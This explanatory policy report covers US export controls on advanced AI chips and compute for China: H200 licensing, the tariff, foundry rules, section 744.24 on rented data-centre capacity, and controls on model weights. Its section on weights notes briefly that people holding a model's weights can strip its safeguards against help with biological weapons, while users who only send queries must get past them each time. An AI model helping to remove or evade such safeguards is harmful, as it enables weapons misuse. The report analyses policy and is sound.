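Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, and BIS changed the policy in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews some applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, the MI325X barely qualifies, and the B200 does not qualify. The memory limit also closes the gap that the H20 exposed, but only for chips that need a licence.

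The policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the same chip goes to China directly from Taiwan or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. So it's now easier, at least on paper, for a Chinese company to get a licence for H200s in Beijing than for H200s in Kuala Lumpur.

An exporter seeking case-by-case review must certify several things:

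- Sales to China will not delay any order from a U.S. customer or take foundry capacity away from chips for U.S. users.
- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau will be at most half of what U.S. customers have received in the same product since its launch.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and companies on the Entity List will have no remote access to them.
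- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there. It can test a sample and cannot have a financial stake in the sale.

The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's permission, transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence. Licence conditions can therefore still restrict weights, even though BIS has since deleted the separate classification for them.

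The policy caps shipments of a chip to China at 50 percent of its past U.S. sales, which discourages chipmakers from designing chips specially for China. A chip with no U.S. customers has a cap of zero, so a chipmaker can't use the policy to sell a new cut-down model only in China. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, it can ship up to 500,000 to China, regardless of how many chips Chinese companies already have from other suppliers.

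### The payment to the government

Trump said that the government would receive 25 percent of the sales. The January rule contains no such fee. The government instead collects the money through a 25 percent import tariff, which Trump imposed in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that foundries make these chips outside the United States, and that the exporter has to bring them in for testing to get the licence, which triggers the tariff. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they re-export, but the exporter can't reclaim this tariff when it ships the chips to China.

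The tariff covers two narrow ranges of processing speed and memory bandwidth, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other U.S. uses are exempt. An H100 would qualify for the same licence review but not owe the tariff, because its slower memory puts it outside both ranges.

The government probably chose this unusual route for legal reasons. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids the government to charge for considering a licence application. An earlier arrangement, under which Nvidia and AMD were to pay 15 percent of their revenue from chips such as the H20, had faced questions on both grounds. The tariff is not formally an export tax, though its only practical purpose seems to be to charge for exports. It applies to the value declared at customs, which may differ from the price the Chinese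 buyer pays.

### Approvals and deliveries

The U.S. government has approved far more chips than China has received. In May 2026, about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few". ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries in August.

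The best figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Licence applications are normally confidential, but Mast used a power in ECRA to publish these records on 19 November. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being listed doesn't by itself block an export licence.

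U.S. records list approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), so the figure is not a count of chips in China. Nvidia doesn't seem to expect a rush of sales there. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that the company's revenue forecast for the following quarter, about $130 billion, assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

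U.S. licensing explains only part of the gap, because Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to import the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's U.S.-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that the chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. U.S. export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so keeping the chips there does not affect the U.S. license.

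### Should the United States sell China weaker chips?

Supporters of the sales argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. Developers write software for the chips they have, and switching to Huawei's would be expensive for a company that has built its systems around Nvidia's software. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument for selling the H20. A ban would also give Huawei a protected market, along with the revenue and customer feedback it needs to improve its chips. The American Action Forum counts lost market share among the costs of export controls to U.S. firms, which use their profits to develop the next generation of chips.

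Opponents reply that China lacks computing power now, and that the H200 is "weak" only compared with the newest American products. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's and higher than that of Huawei's 910C. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 390,000 B200s or nearly 1.1 million 910Cs. Chinese companies could use them to train models and serve customers, and some of those models could help the Chinese military, whatever the buyer certifies about end use.

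The disagreement depends largely on whether access to American chips would make China build fewer of its own. The evidence so far is against the argument that it would. Beijing has restricted H200 imports while its own chipmakers take more of the market, which suggests that it doesn't intend to let its companies become dependent on American chips. It can let them in when domestic supply is short and block them when Huawei needs customers. If it does, the United States will supply computing power when China most needs it and gain little lasting influence. Low deliveries have kept the harm small, but the approvals allow Beijing to let in more chips, and the 50 percent cap doesn't limit how quickly the approved chips arrive.

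The case for selling a chip to China is stronger when China can already make comparable chips in large numbers, because the sale then adds little to China's computing power and still takes revenue from Huawei. The H200 doesn't clearly meet that test. The right limit would also rise over time. Nvidia has shipped its Vera Rubin platform, two generations after the H200, and a fixed TPP limit falls further behind the chips American companies use.

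Case-by-case review offers little protection if staff don't have time to check the buyer's customers and security. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### The licence requirement for five more countries

Chinese companies have also obtained chips outside China. At the July hearing that AsiaOne reported, Representative Bill Huizenga criticised BIS guidance about a possible loophole that may have let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Kessler said companies without licences should report themselves, but Huizenga wanted BIS to say plainly that they couldn't keep the chips.

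The November 2026 rule makes such purchases harder because its licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the buyer has no connection to China. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also covers related software and technology, and that it restores older licence requirements for three EAR country groups, which together include much of Central Asia and the Middle East. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

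Companies with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent are excluded from the licence requirement, but only if the seller reports the transaction to BIS. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or French company building there needs one. The reports should help BIS learn where large numbers of chips are. An exporter relying on the exclusion also has to identify the buyer's parent company before shipping.

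The exclusion makes sense for enforcement, since U.S. officials can subpoena or fine an American parent much more easily than a foreign one. It is less convincing as a guide to who will use the chips, because an American cloud company can rent its Malaysian servers to a customer in Shanghai. The rule's separate control on data centres therefore matters too. Local competitors will also see the exclusion as favouring American business, and BIS needs their governments' help to catch smugglers.

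BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the U.S. export control system. People and companies involved could go on the Entity List or face a temporary ban on receiving exports. BIS hasn't defined "tolerate", so a government can't tell how many prosecutions or inspections would be enough. The vagueness gives Washington room to negotiate, but a clear list of steps would make it easier for a willing government to comply.

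The rule includes a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on the way, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. This is odd, since exporters will ask BIS to interpret the text.

### Foundries and chip packagers

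A Chinese company that can't buy an AI chip may try to design one and have a foreign foundry make it. The customer sends the foundry a design file and a description, and can lie about what the chip is for. In 2024 researchers found silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, even though TSMC could not legally supply it to Huawei. The silicon had apparently come through another customer.

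BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry makes a logic chip with an advanced process, roughly the "16/14 nanometre" generation or newer, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed for data centres. The same presumption applies to companies that package and test the finished silicon. Foundries and these companies need whatever licence a powerful AI chip would need, unless they can overcome the presumption.

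Under the January 2025 rule, there were two main ways to do this. The chip could come from a designer that BIS had approved, or from an "authorized" designer in a trusted country that met BIS's conditions. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packager could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion. BIS also planned higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance, but a packager can check it much more easily than a customer's account of what the chip will do.

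The November 2026 rule leaves fewer of these options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Whether a designer loses an option depends on where it is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says the change applies to designers in places where receiving AI chips requires a licence, and that it wants more oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. A Chinese firm designing a processor for phones or cars may therefore need its foundry to get a licence, even if the processor is useless for training large models. This burdens ordinary trade, but asking the designer for proof is more sensible than relying on the foundry to spot a lie, because a false description is easy to give and a foundry's mistake can produce hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

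### Bills in Congress

BIS set most of these limits by regulation, so a later administration can loosen them the same way. Two bills would put some limits into statute.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write restrictions on the most powerful chips into law. According to the American Action Forum, it would also require the government to verify that buyers don't support military or surveillance activities that threaten U.S. interests, and it would make exports to trusted allies easier under strict security conditions. The bill would give Congress time to review and block large chip sales, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. It was still pending in mid-2026, when some lawmakers were trying to attach parts of it and similar bills to the annual defence bill.

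The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act that December. A month later, BIS adopted a weaker version, which requires exporters of H200-class chips to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. This requirement relies heavily on the exporter's own figures, and BIS can drop it at any time.

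A statute would make it harder for a President to trade chip limits for concessions on rare earths or tariffs. It would also be slow to change, a serious drawback when the best chips of one year are two generations old three years later. To address this, Congress could set the review procedure in law and let BIS update the technical thresholds, requiring it to notify Congress before each increase.

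## Restricting rented computing power

Limits on chip sales achieve little if the buyer can rent the same chips. A customer in Shanghai can upload its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the weights. Until November 2026 this was usually legal, as long as the data centre didn't belong to a Chinese company.

The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. Nvidia would have needed a licence to ship those chips directly to INF Tech, and BIS would probably have refused it.

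### Why renting was not an export

BIS sometimes publishes advisory opinions, which answer companies' questions about how the EAR apply to them. In one from January 2009, it decided that the EAR did not cover computing sold over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A provider that rents out a server sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, so it exports nothing. If the customer uploads a controlled design to a server abroad, the customer is the exporter.

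In January 2011 BIS also concluded that the provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign engineers who maintain its servers, since it does not export its customers' data. BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014 and, according to Wiley, also held that foreigners could use a program on a U.S. server without this counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

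The opinions are a fair reading of the definition of an export, which requires something to move, but they fit poorly with the aims of the chip controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says the government's stated aims since 2018 include reducing China's access to computing and AI applications as well as chips. A company that wants to train a model needs computing power but doesn't particularly need to own the hardware.

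### Earlier attempts

BIS first tried to find out who was renting computing power by proposing, in January 2024, that U.S. cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of export control law. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and required their foreign resellers to do the same. They would also have told the Commerce Department when a foreign customer might use their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, had provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10²⁶ operations, counting every addition and multiplication in training.

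This proposal would not have required a licence for ordinary rentals. A Chinese developer that gave its real name could have kept renting unless Commerce took further action against it, and a Malaysian provider that wasn't reselling a U.S. company's service would have had no duties. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The announcements since mid-2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* include no final version of the proposal.

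BIS then turned to chip sales, warning in May 2025 that selling chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few sellers would know that a model was meant for either of those uses.

The January 2026 policy on H200-class chips went into more detail about remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that buyers must screen their own customers to keep out prohibited parties, including those with ties to foreign militaries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that applicants must describe those screening procedures to BIS. But these requirements applied only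 to chips that BIS licensed for China, so they did not cover remote users of chips elsewhere, such as an H100 in Osaka.

### How section 744.24 works

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a licence to supply chips that will be used for large-scale computing for Chinese companies, but leaves renting outside the definition of an export. BIS has long used similar end-use controls for goods that might go into missiles or nuclear weapons.

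Suppose a Japanese company orders AI servers for a data centre in Osaka and plans to rent them to a developer in Hangzhou. The server maker first checks whether the section covers the servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips under 3A090 and computers under 4A090, along with related software and technology. It also covers products with other classification numbers that contain chips of this class, such as some encryption equipment. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or Nvidia's H20, which falls just below the 3A090 thresholds.

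The licence requirement also depends on what the server maker knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a seller isn't protected by taking care never to ask who will rent the servers. If it asks, gets a plausible false answer and sees nothing suspicious, it probably has no knowledge, and without knowledge the section requires no licence.

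BIS applies the same headquarters and ultimate-parent test to the customer using the computing power as it does to a buyer of chips. The test therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of the Hangzhou developer, but not a Toronto company whose founders are all Chinese citizens, unless that company has a parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Because BIS includes "direct or indirect access", a developer can't avoid the requirement by renting from a data centre through a reseller.

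An exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS says they don't pose the same national security threat. The exception is a considerable help to companies such as ByteDance, but it depends on what the customer runs, and the same chips can train a language model. An operator relying on it needs some way to notice if the customer starts running something else.

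BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial when Chinese companies want to own chips abroad. The Hangzhou developer would face that presumption if it set up its own data centre in Osaka, while the Japanese company does not. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator can cut off a customer more easily than a subsidiary can cut off its parent.

The section also covers chips that reached a data centre before anyone planned to rent them to a Chinese company. Renting them to one later is an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. If the Japanese operator bought its servers for a French customer and later wants to rent them to the Hangzhou developer, it needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including companies that took no part in the original sale.

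Section 744.24 has no de minimis level, so building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid it either. The section also covers American cloud companies. A company with a U.S. parent can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the location-based licence, as long as the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The company is still subject to section 744.24 if it plans to serve a large Chinese customer there.

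The table applies the section to several arrangements, assuming the parties know the facts. Other parts of the EAR may still require a licence.

| Arrangement | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Osaka operator orders 1,000 H100s to rent to a Hangzhou developer | Yes, for the supplier |
| Same order, but for 700 H100s at a site with no links to others | No |
| Osaka operator moves 1,000 H100s from a French customer to the developer | Yes, for the operator |
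| Developer's Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 new H100s in Osaka | Yes, for the supplier |
| Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka only for product recommendations | No |
| Hangzhou developer rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No |

Data centres that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS's timetable for deciding an application also runs to 90 days, not counting any pauses, so an operator that applied in December could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. The operator could cut the customer back below the threshold while it waits.

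An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This unusual penalty probably reflects the rule's legal basis. An operator that continues an old rental hasn't exported or transferred anything new, so BIS threatens to restrict its supply of future chips. Losing that supply may be worse than a fine for a company that has to replace its hardware every few years.

### How much computing the threshold allows

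A licence is required when access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, added up across all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide access to 757 of them (11,984,824 TPP) without a licence under this section. A 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656 and trigger the requirement.

To see what 757 chips can do, divide their TPP by the bit length to get their peak speed in trillions of operations per second. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers:

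11,984,824 ÷ 16 = about 749,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported using 38 to 43 percent of the theoretical peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

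At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten and a half years. Frontier developers have already trained models with more operations than that. A Chinese company could not keep up with them using one data centre below the threshold.

Newer chips barely change this result, because TPP already accounts for their speed.

| Chip | Most chips below the threshold | 16-bit operations in 90 days | Combined memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
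|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 757 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,536 |
| Nvidia H200 | 757 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,634 |
| AMD MI325X | 573 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,438 |
| Nvidia B200 | 333 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,664 |

Training at lower precision would shorten that time. TPP treats one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations, so a developer that can train just as well with 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations from the same allowance, which cuts the ten and a half years to a little over five. The B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, which would cut the time to about two years and eight months if training worked as well and the chips stayed equally busy. The limit will therefore loosen as developers learn to train with less precise numbers, even if BIS never changes it.

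Memory bandwidth matters more for running models than for training them. The threshold for rentals has no bandwidth limit like the one for sales to China, so an operator can offer either 757 H100s or 757 H200s, even though the H200s have over 40 percent more bandwidth and can often produce answers faster.

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may still be harmful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757 such chips, the same run would take about five months. Matching V3, which was released in December 2024, would not put a company at the frontier now, but the model impressed many people at the time and took far less computing to train than the largest American models. A company can also download a model with freely available weights and train it further for a particular purpose, which usually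 takes much less computing than training one from scratch.

The threshold limits the biggest training runs fairly well but does a poor job of limiting military uses of smaller models. BIS says the danger includes training and running advanced models for purposes such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. A lower threshold would cover more of that work, but it would also cover many more ordinary business customers, whose applications BIS would have to review.

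The threshold measures computing speed but not rental time. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while a customer that rents 757 for a year does not, although the second gets about 55 times as much computing. Commerce could also have limited total chip-hours, but when a supplier ships a server, it can't know how many hours a future customer will use.

It is also unclear whether to combine the computing power of several Chinese customers in one building. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" from a listed place, which suggests a separate count for each. But Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies", and the firm advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Two unrelated developers with 400 H100s each might be under the threshold if counted separately but over it if counted together.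 Counting them together is safer for the operator.

### Splitting the work

A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s from each of several providers. Ten providers would give it 7,570 chips, enough for 10²⁶ operations in just over a year. With forty-three providers, it could finish in 90 days if splitting the work among them didn't slow it down.

Splitting a training run across providers slows it down, because thousands of chips ordinarily exchange updates every few seconds, and connections between cities are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers have reduced this problem. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model. The experiments used small language models,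 and a run across 43 commercial providers would be much harder to manage.

BIS has tried to deal with this by counting the computing of linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describe these as sites connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they pool their computing, spread jobs among themselves and keep copies of the same data, in effect working as one facility. This plainly covers one operator that divides a large cluster among three buildings. It is less clear whether it covers ten competing operators connected only by a customer's software. A joint training run does make their chips work as a whole, at least for a while. But if the customer tells none of the operators about the others, their suppliers won't have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

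Much useful work needs no such connection. A company can answer its customers' queries from twenty separate sites, run small experiments at each, or have copies of a model produce training data for a later one. The threshold does little to stop a developer from doing this with many small rentals. These are harder to arrange than one big rental, and each contract gives someone another chance to notice who the customer is. Still, splitting the work this way looks like the easiest way around the rule outside the United States. To stop it, someone would have to compare customer records across providers, and section 744.24 doesn't create a common register of them.

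### Data centres inside the United States

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but its more detailed explanation refers to data centres "wherever located". The second phrase might suggest that the rule covers a data centre in Virginia.

Section 744.24 doesn't cover chips in U.S. data centres, because it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Moving chips from California to Virginia is not an export. Shipping them from a Taiwanese factory to Virginia is not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country, so the operator of a U.S. data centre doesn't make one by switching its chips from a French customer to a Chinese one. "Wherever located" means that the data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise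 described the aim as preventing evasion through data centres in third countries.

If an operator links a site in Virginia to one in Toronto, it is uncertain whether the computing power at both would count towards the threshold when someone ships chips to Toronto. Even if it did, the licence would still be for the Canadian shipment.

Chinese companies use American data centres, and *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has been letting them use Nvidia hardware there under both Trump and Biden. A press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), nevertheless described the November rule as blocking Chinese AI firms from remote access to advanced American chips. Under section 744.24, the Hangzhou developer's supplier in Osaka needs a licence for 758 H100s, but the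 developer can rent 50,000 in Texas without one.

There are reasons to treat chips in the United States differently from chips abroad. American authorities can demand an American operator's records and order it to stop, which they can't easily do in Malaysia. Rentals also bring money to U.S. companies, and separate rules still forbid Americans from supporting certain military and intelligence work. But the chips' location makes little difference to the risk that a Chinese company will train a powerful model, because the company can download the weights and run them at home. The same November rule deleted the export classification for weights. This gap is bigger than any a developer could exploit by splitting its rentals, and BIS can't close it by broadening the meaning of "export" to cover a delivery to Texas.

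### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap in controls on rented computing power by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the President control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and certain activities of Americans. The bill would add remote access, meaning access over a network to a controlled item that is somewhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then require a licence for the rental itself, even without a shipment or a change of use. This could cover chips in Texas and chips that reached a foreign data centre years ago.

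The bill would not ban any particular rental, and BIS would still have to decide which items, customers and amounts of computing to control. A badly drafted rule under the new power could burden far more people than section 744.24 does, because millions of foreigners use controlled hardware over the internet every day without knowing it. But a direct control could put the duty on the cloud provider, which can see the customer's account, rather than on a chip seller, which has to predict what its buyer's customers will do.

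The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It went to the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles export controls, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version, which the House passed in September 2024, lapsed in the same way. The November rule makes the bill seem less urgent, since the most obvious foreign rentals now need a licence, but the rule doesn't cover the rentals for which BIS most clearly needs new authority.

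### Rentals before the rule

Morrison Foerster reports that in the November rule, BIS also made several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users. The firm calls these assertions "significant but contestable". If BIS is right that some of those projects needed licences, companies that believed they were following the law may have broken it.

Part of the trouble is the wording of the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2023 for Chinese-owned companies abroad. It covers advanced chips sent "for" such a company. A chip that a Malaysian operator buys and rents to a Chinese developer is, in ordinary English, arguably for the developer. But the example in BIS's earlier text of the regulation was a Chinese cloud provider located abroad, which suggests that the rule meant companies that receive the chips. The advisory opinions supported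 that reading, and an operator that had read them could reasonably have thought it was allowed to rent chips to a Chinese company.

Even the narrower version of the 2023 requirement caused confusion. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed it for the most powerful class of chips, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too. BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the older requirement had applied all along. It added that, "until further notice", genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the EAR did not have to stop using chips they already had.

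BIS would have a strong case against a seller that shipped Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's own subsidiary in Singapore. Its case against a seller that supplied chips to a Malaysian operator whose tenants were Chinese looks much weaker, unless there was evidence of a military use or the operator was a front. Punishing that seller would also discourage companies from relying on BIS's written advice, which BIS needs them to follow. BIS would do better to say plainly which past arrangements it intends to pursue.

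### Comments on the rule

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says companies' comments should address, in particular, the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. The comments may be unusually important because BIS has to interpret a rule it did not write. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a U.S. think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

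An operator that serves Chinese customers can't wait for the answers, because the rule is already in force and the deadline for existing services falls 29 days after comments close.

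## Restricting access to AI models

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to use one that an American company has trained. The U.S. government has tried twice to restrict such use, first with the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights and then with the June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models. Neither control is in force now.

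### Weights, queries and outputs

A restriction can apply to a model's weights, to the ability to send the model queries, or to the answers it produces.

| What the rule controls | What the foreign user gets | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy to run, alter or pass on | No |
| Queries | Answers, for as long as the account stays open | Yes, by closing the account |
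| Outputs | One piece of text or code | No |

Weights are the most valuable of these to an adversary. Developers build in safeguards to stop their models from helping with things like biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that someone with the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. A customer who only sends queries has to get past them every time, while the developer monitors the account.

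Export law may already cover some model outputs. If a user in Shanghai asks a model how to build an advanced AI chip and gets a working design, the design could be controlled technology even if the model isn't. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* attributes a version of this theory to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Complying would be very hard, because a provider would have to classify each answer before sending it. The theory also does little to justify banning a whole model in advance, since the answers don't exist yet.

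### How ECCN 4E091 worked

The Biden administration chose to control model weights but not queries to the models. Its AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

BIS used the number of operations used in training as a rough measure of a model's ability. A developer budgets these operations before training begins, so it knows by then whether the rule will apply. But two models with the same budget can differ greatly in ability if one developer has better methods. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

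The control had several exclusions:

- It did not cover published weights, however powerful the model.
- A developer could fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without coming under the control, up to a limit. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher.
- It did not cover a private model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model.

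For example, if matching the best published model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of that would be 10²⁵, so the fine-tuning limit would be 2 × 10²⁵. If matching it took 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would rise to 5 × 10²⁵, and private models trained with less than 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence. A Chinese developer could therefore exempt some American models from U.S. controls by publishing a strong model of its own. This is sensible, because an adversary does not need to steal a model when a stronger one is freely available.

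Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. BIS presumed approval for eighteen listed U.S. partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and denial for everywhere else. A licence exception let companies based in the United States or one of these partners keep weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. An American company could have put its model on its own servers in Brazil this way, and a Brazilian company could have queried it, but BIS would probably have refused a licence to give the Brazilian company the weights.

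The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced on advanced chips subject to the EAR, wherever the training took place. But companies based in the United States or a listed country didn't need deemed-export licences for their foreign employees, so an American laboratory could let its Indian or Chinese engineers work on its models without one.

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule, and never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule then removed ECCN 4E091.

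That leaves no standing classification for model weights. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, but they are EAR99 unless another entry on the Commerce Control List covers them. An American developer would still need a licence to send them to Iran, to a Chinese military-intelligence service or to a company whose Entity List entry covers everything under the EAR. It could generally send them to an unlisted company in Hangzhou without a licence, provided it knew of no prohibited use. American developers have strong commercial reasons not to do this with their best models, but the government no longer requires them to get a licence first.

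The deletion also affects models trained on rented chips. Under 4E091, a Chinese developer that trained a sufficiently large private model in Texas would have needed a licence to download the weights to China. BIS had warned U.S. cloud providers to ask about exports when they helped train such a model for a company based outside the listed countries. Section 744.24 does not restrict downloading the weights to China.

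### Why published weights are outside the rules

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, software and technology are "published" when they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Published material is generally not subject to the EAR, regardless of who downloads it or what country they are in.

Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company could have needed a licence to email its model weights to one customer in Mexico, but not to publish them online for anyone to download, including people in Mexico, China or North Korea. A Chinese developer renting chips in Texas could also have avoided the control by publishing its finished model, as many Chinese developers do anyway.

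The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded published models because, in January 2025, it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies had used published models to build some of the best translation tools, and independent researchers used the models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. BIS promised to monitor the risks and said it might act later.

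BIS can narrow the exclusion by regulation. It has already done so for some files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun, which remain under the EAR even when someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for powerful models, but developers would almost certainly challenge it as a restriction on speech. The exception would also have to take effect before a model is published, because BIS can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. BIS could do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it trained in China on Chinese chips.

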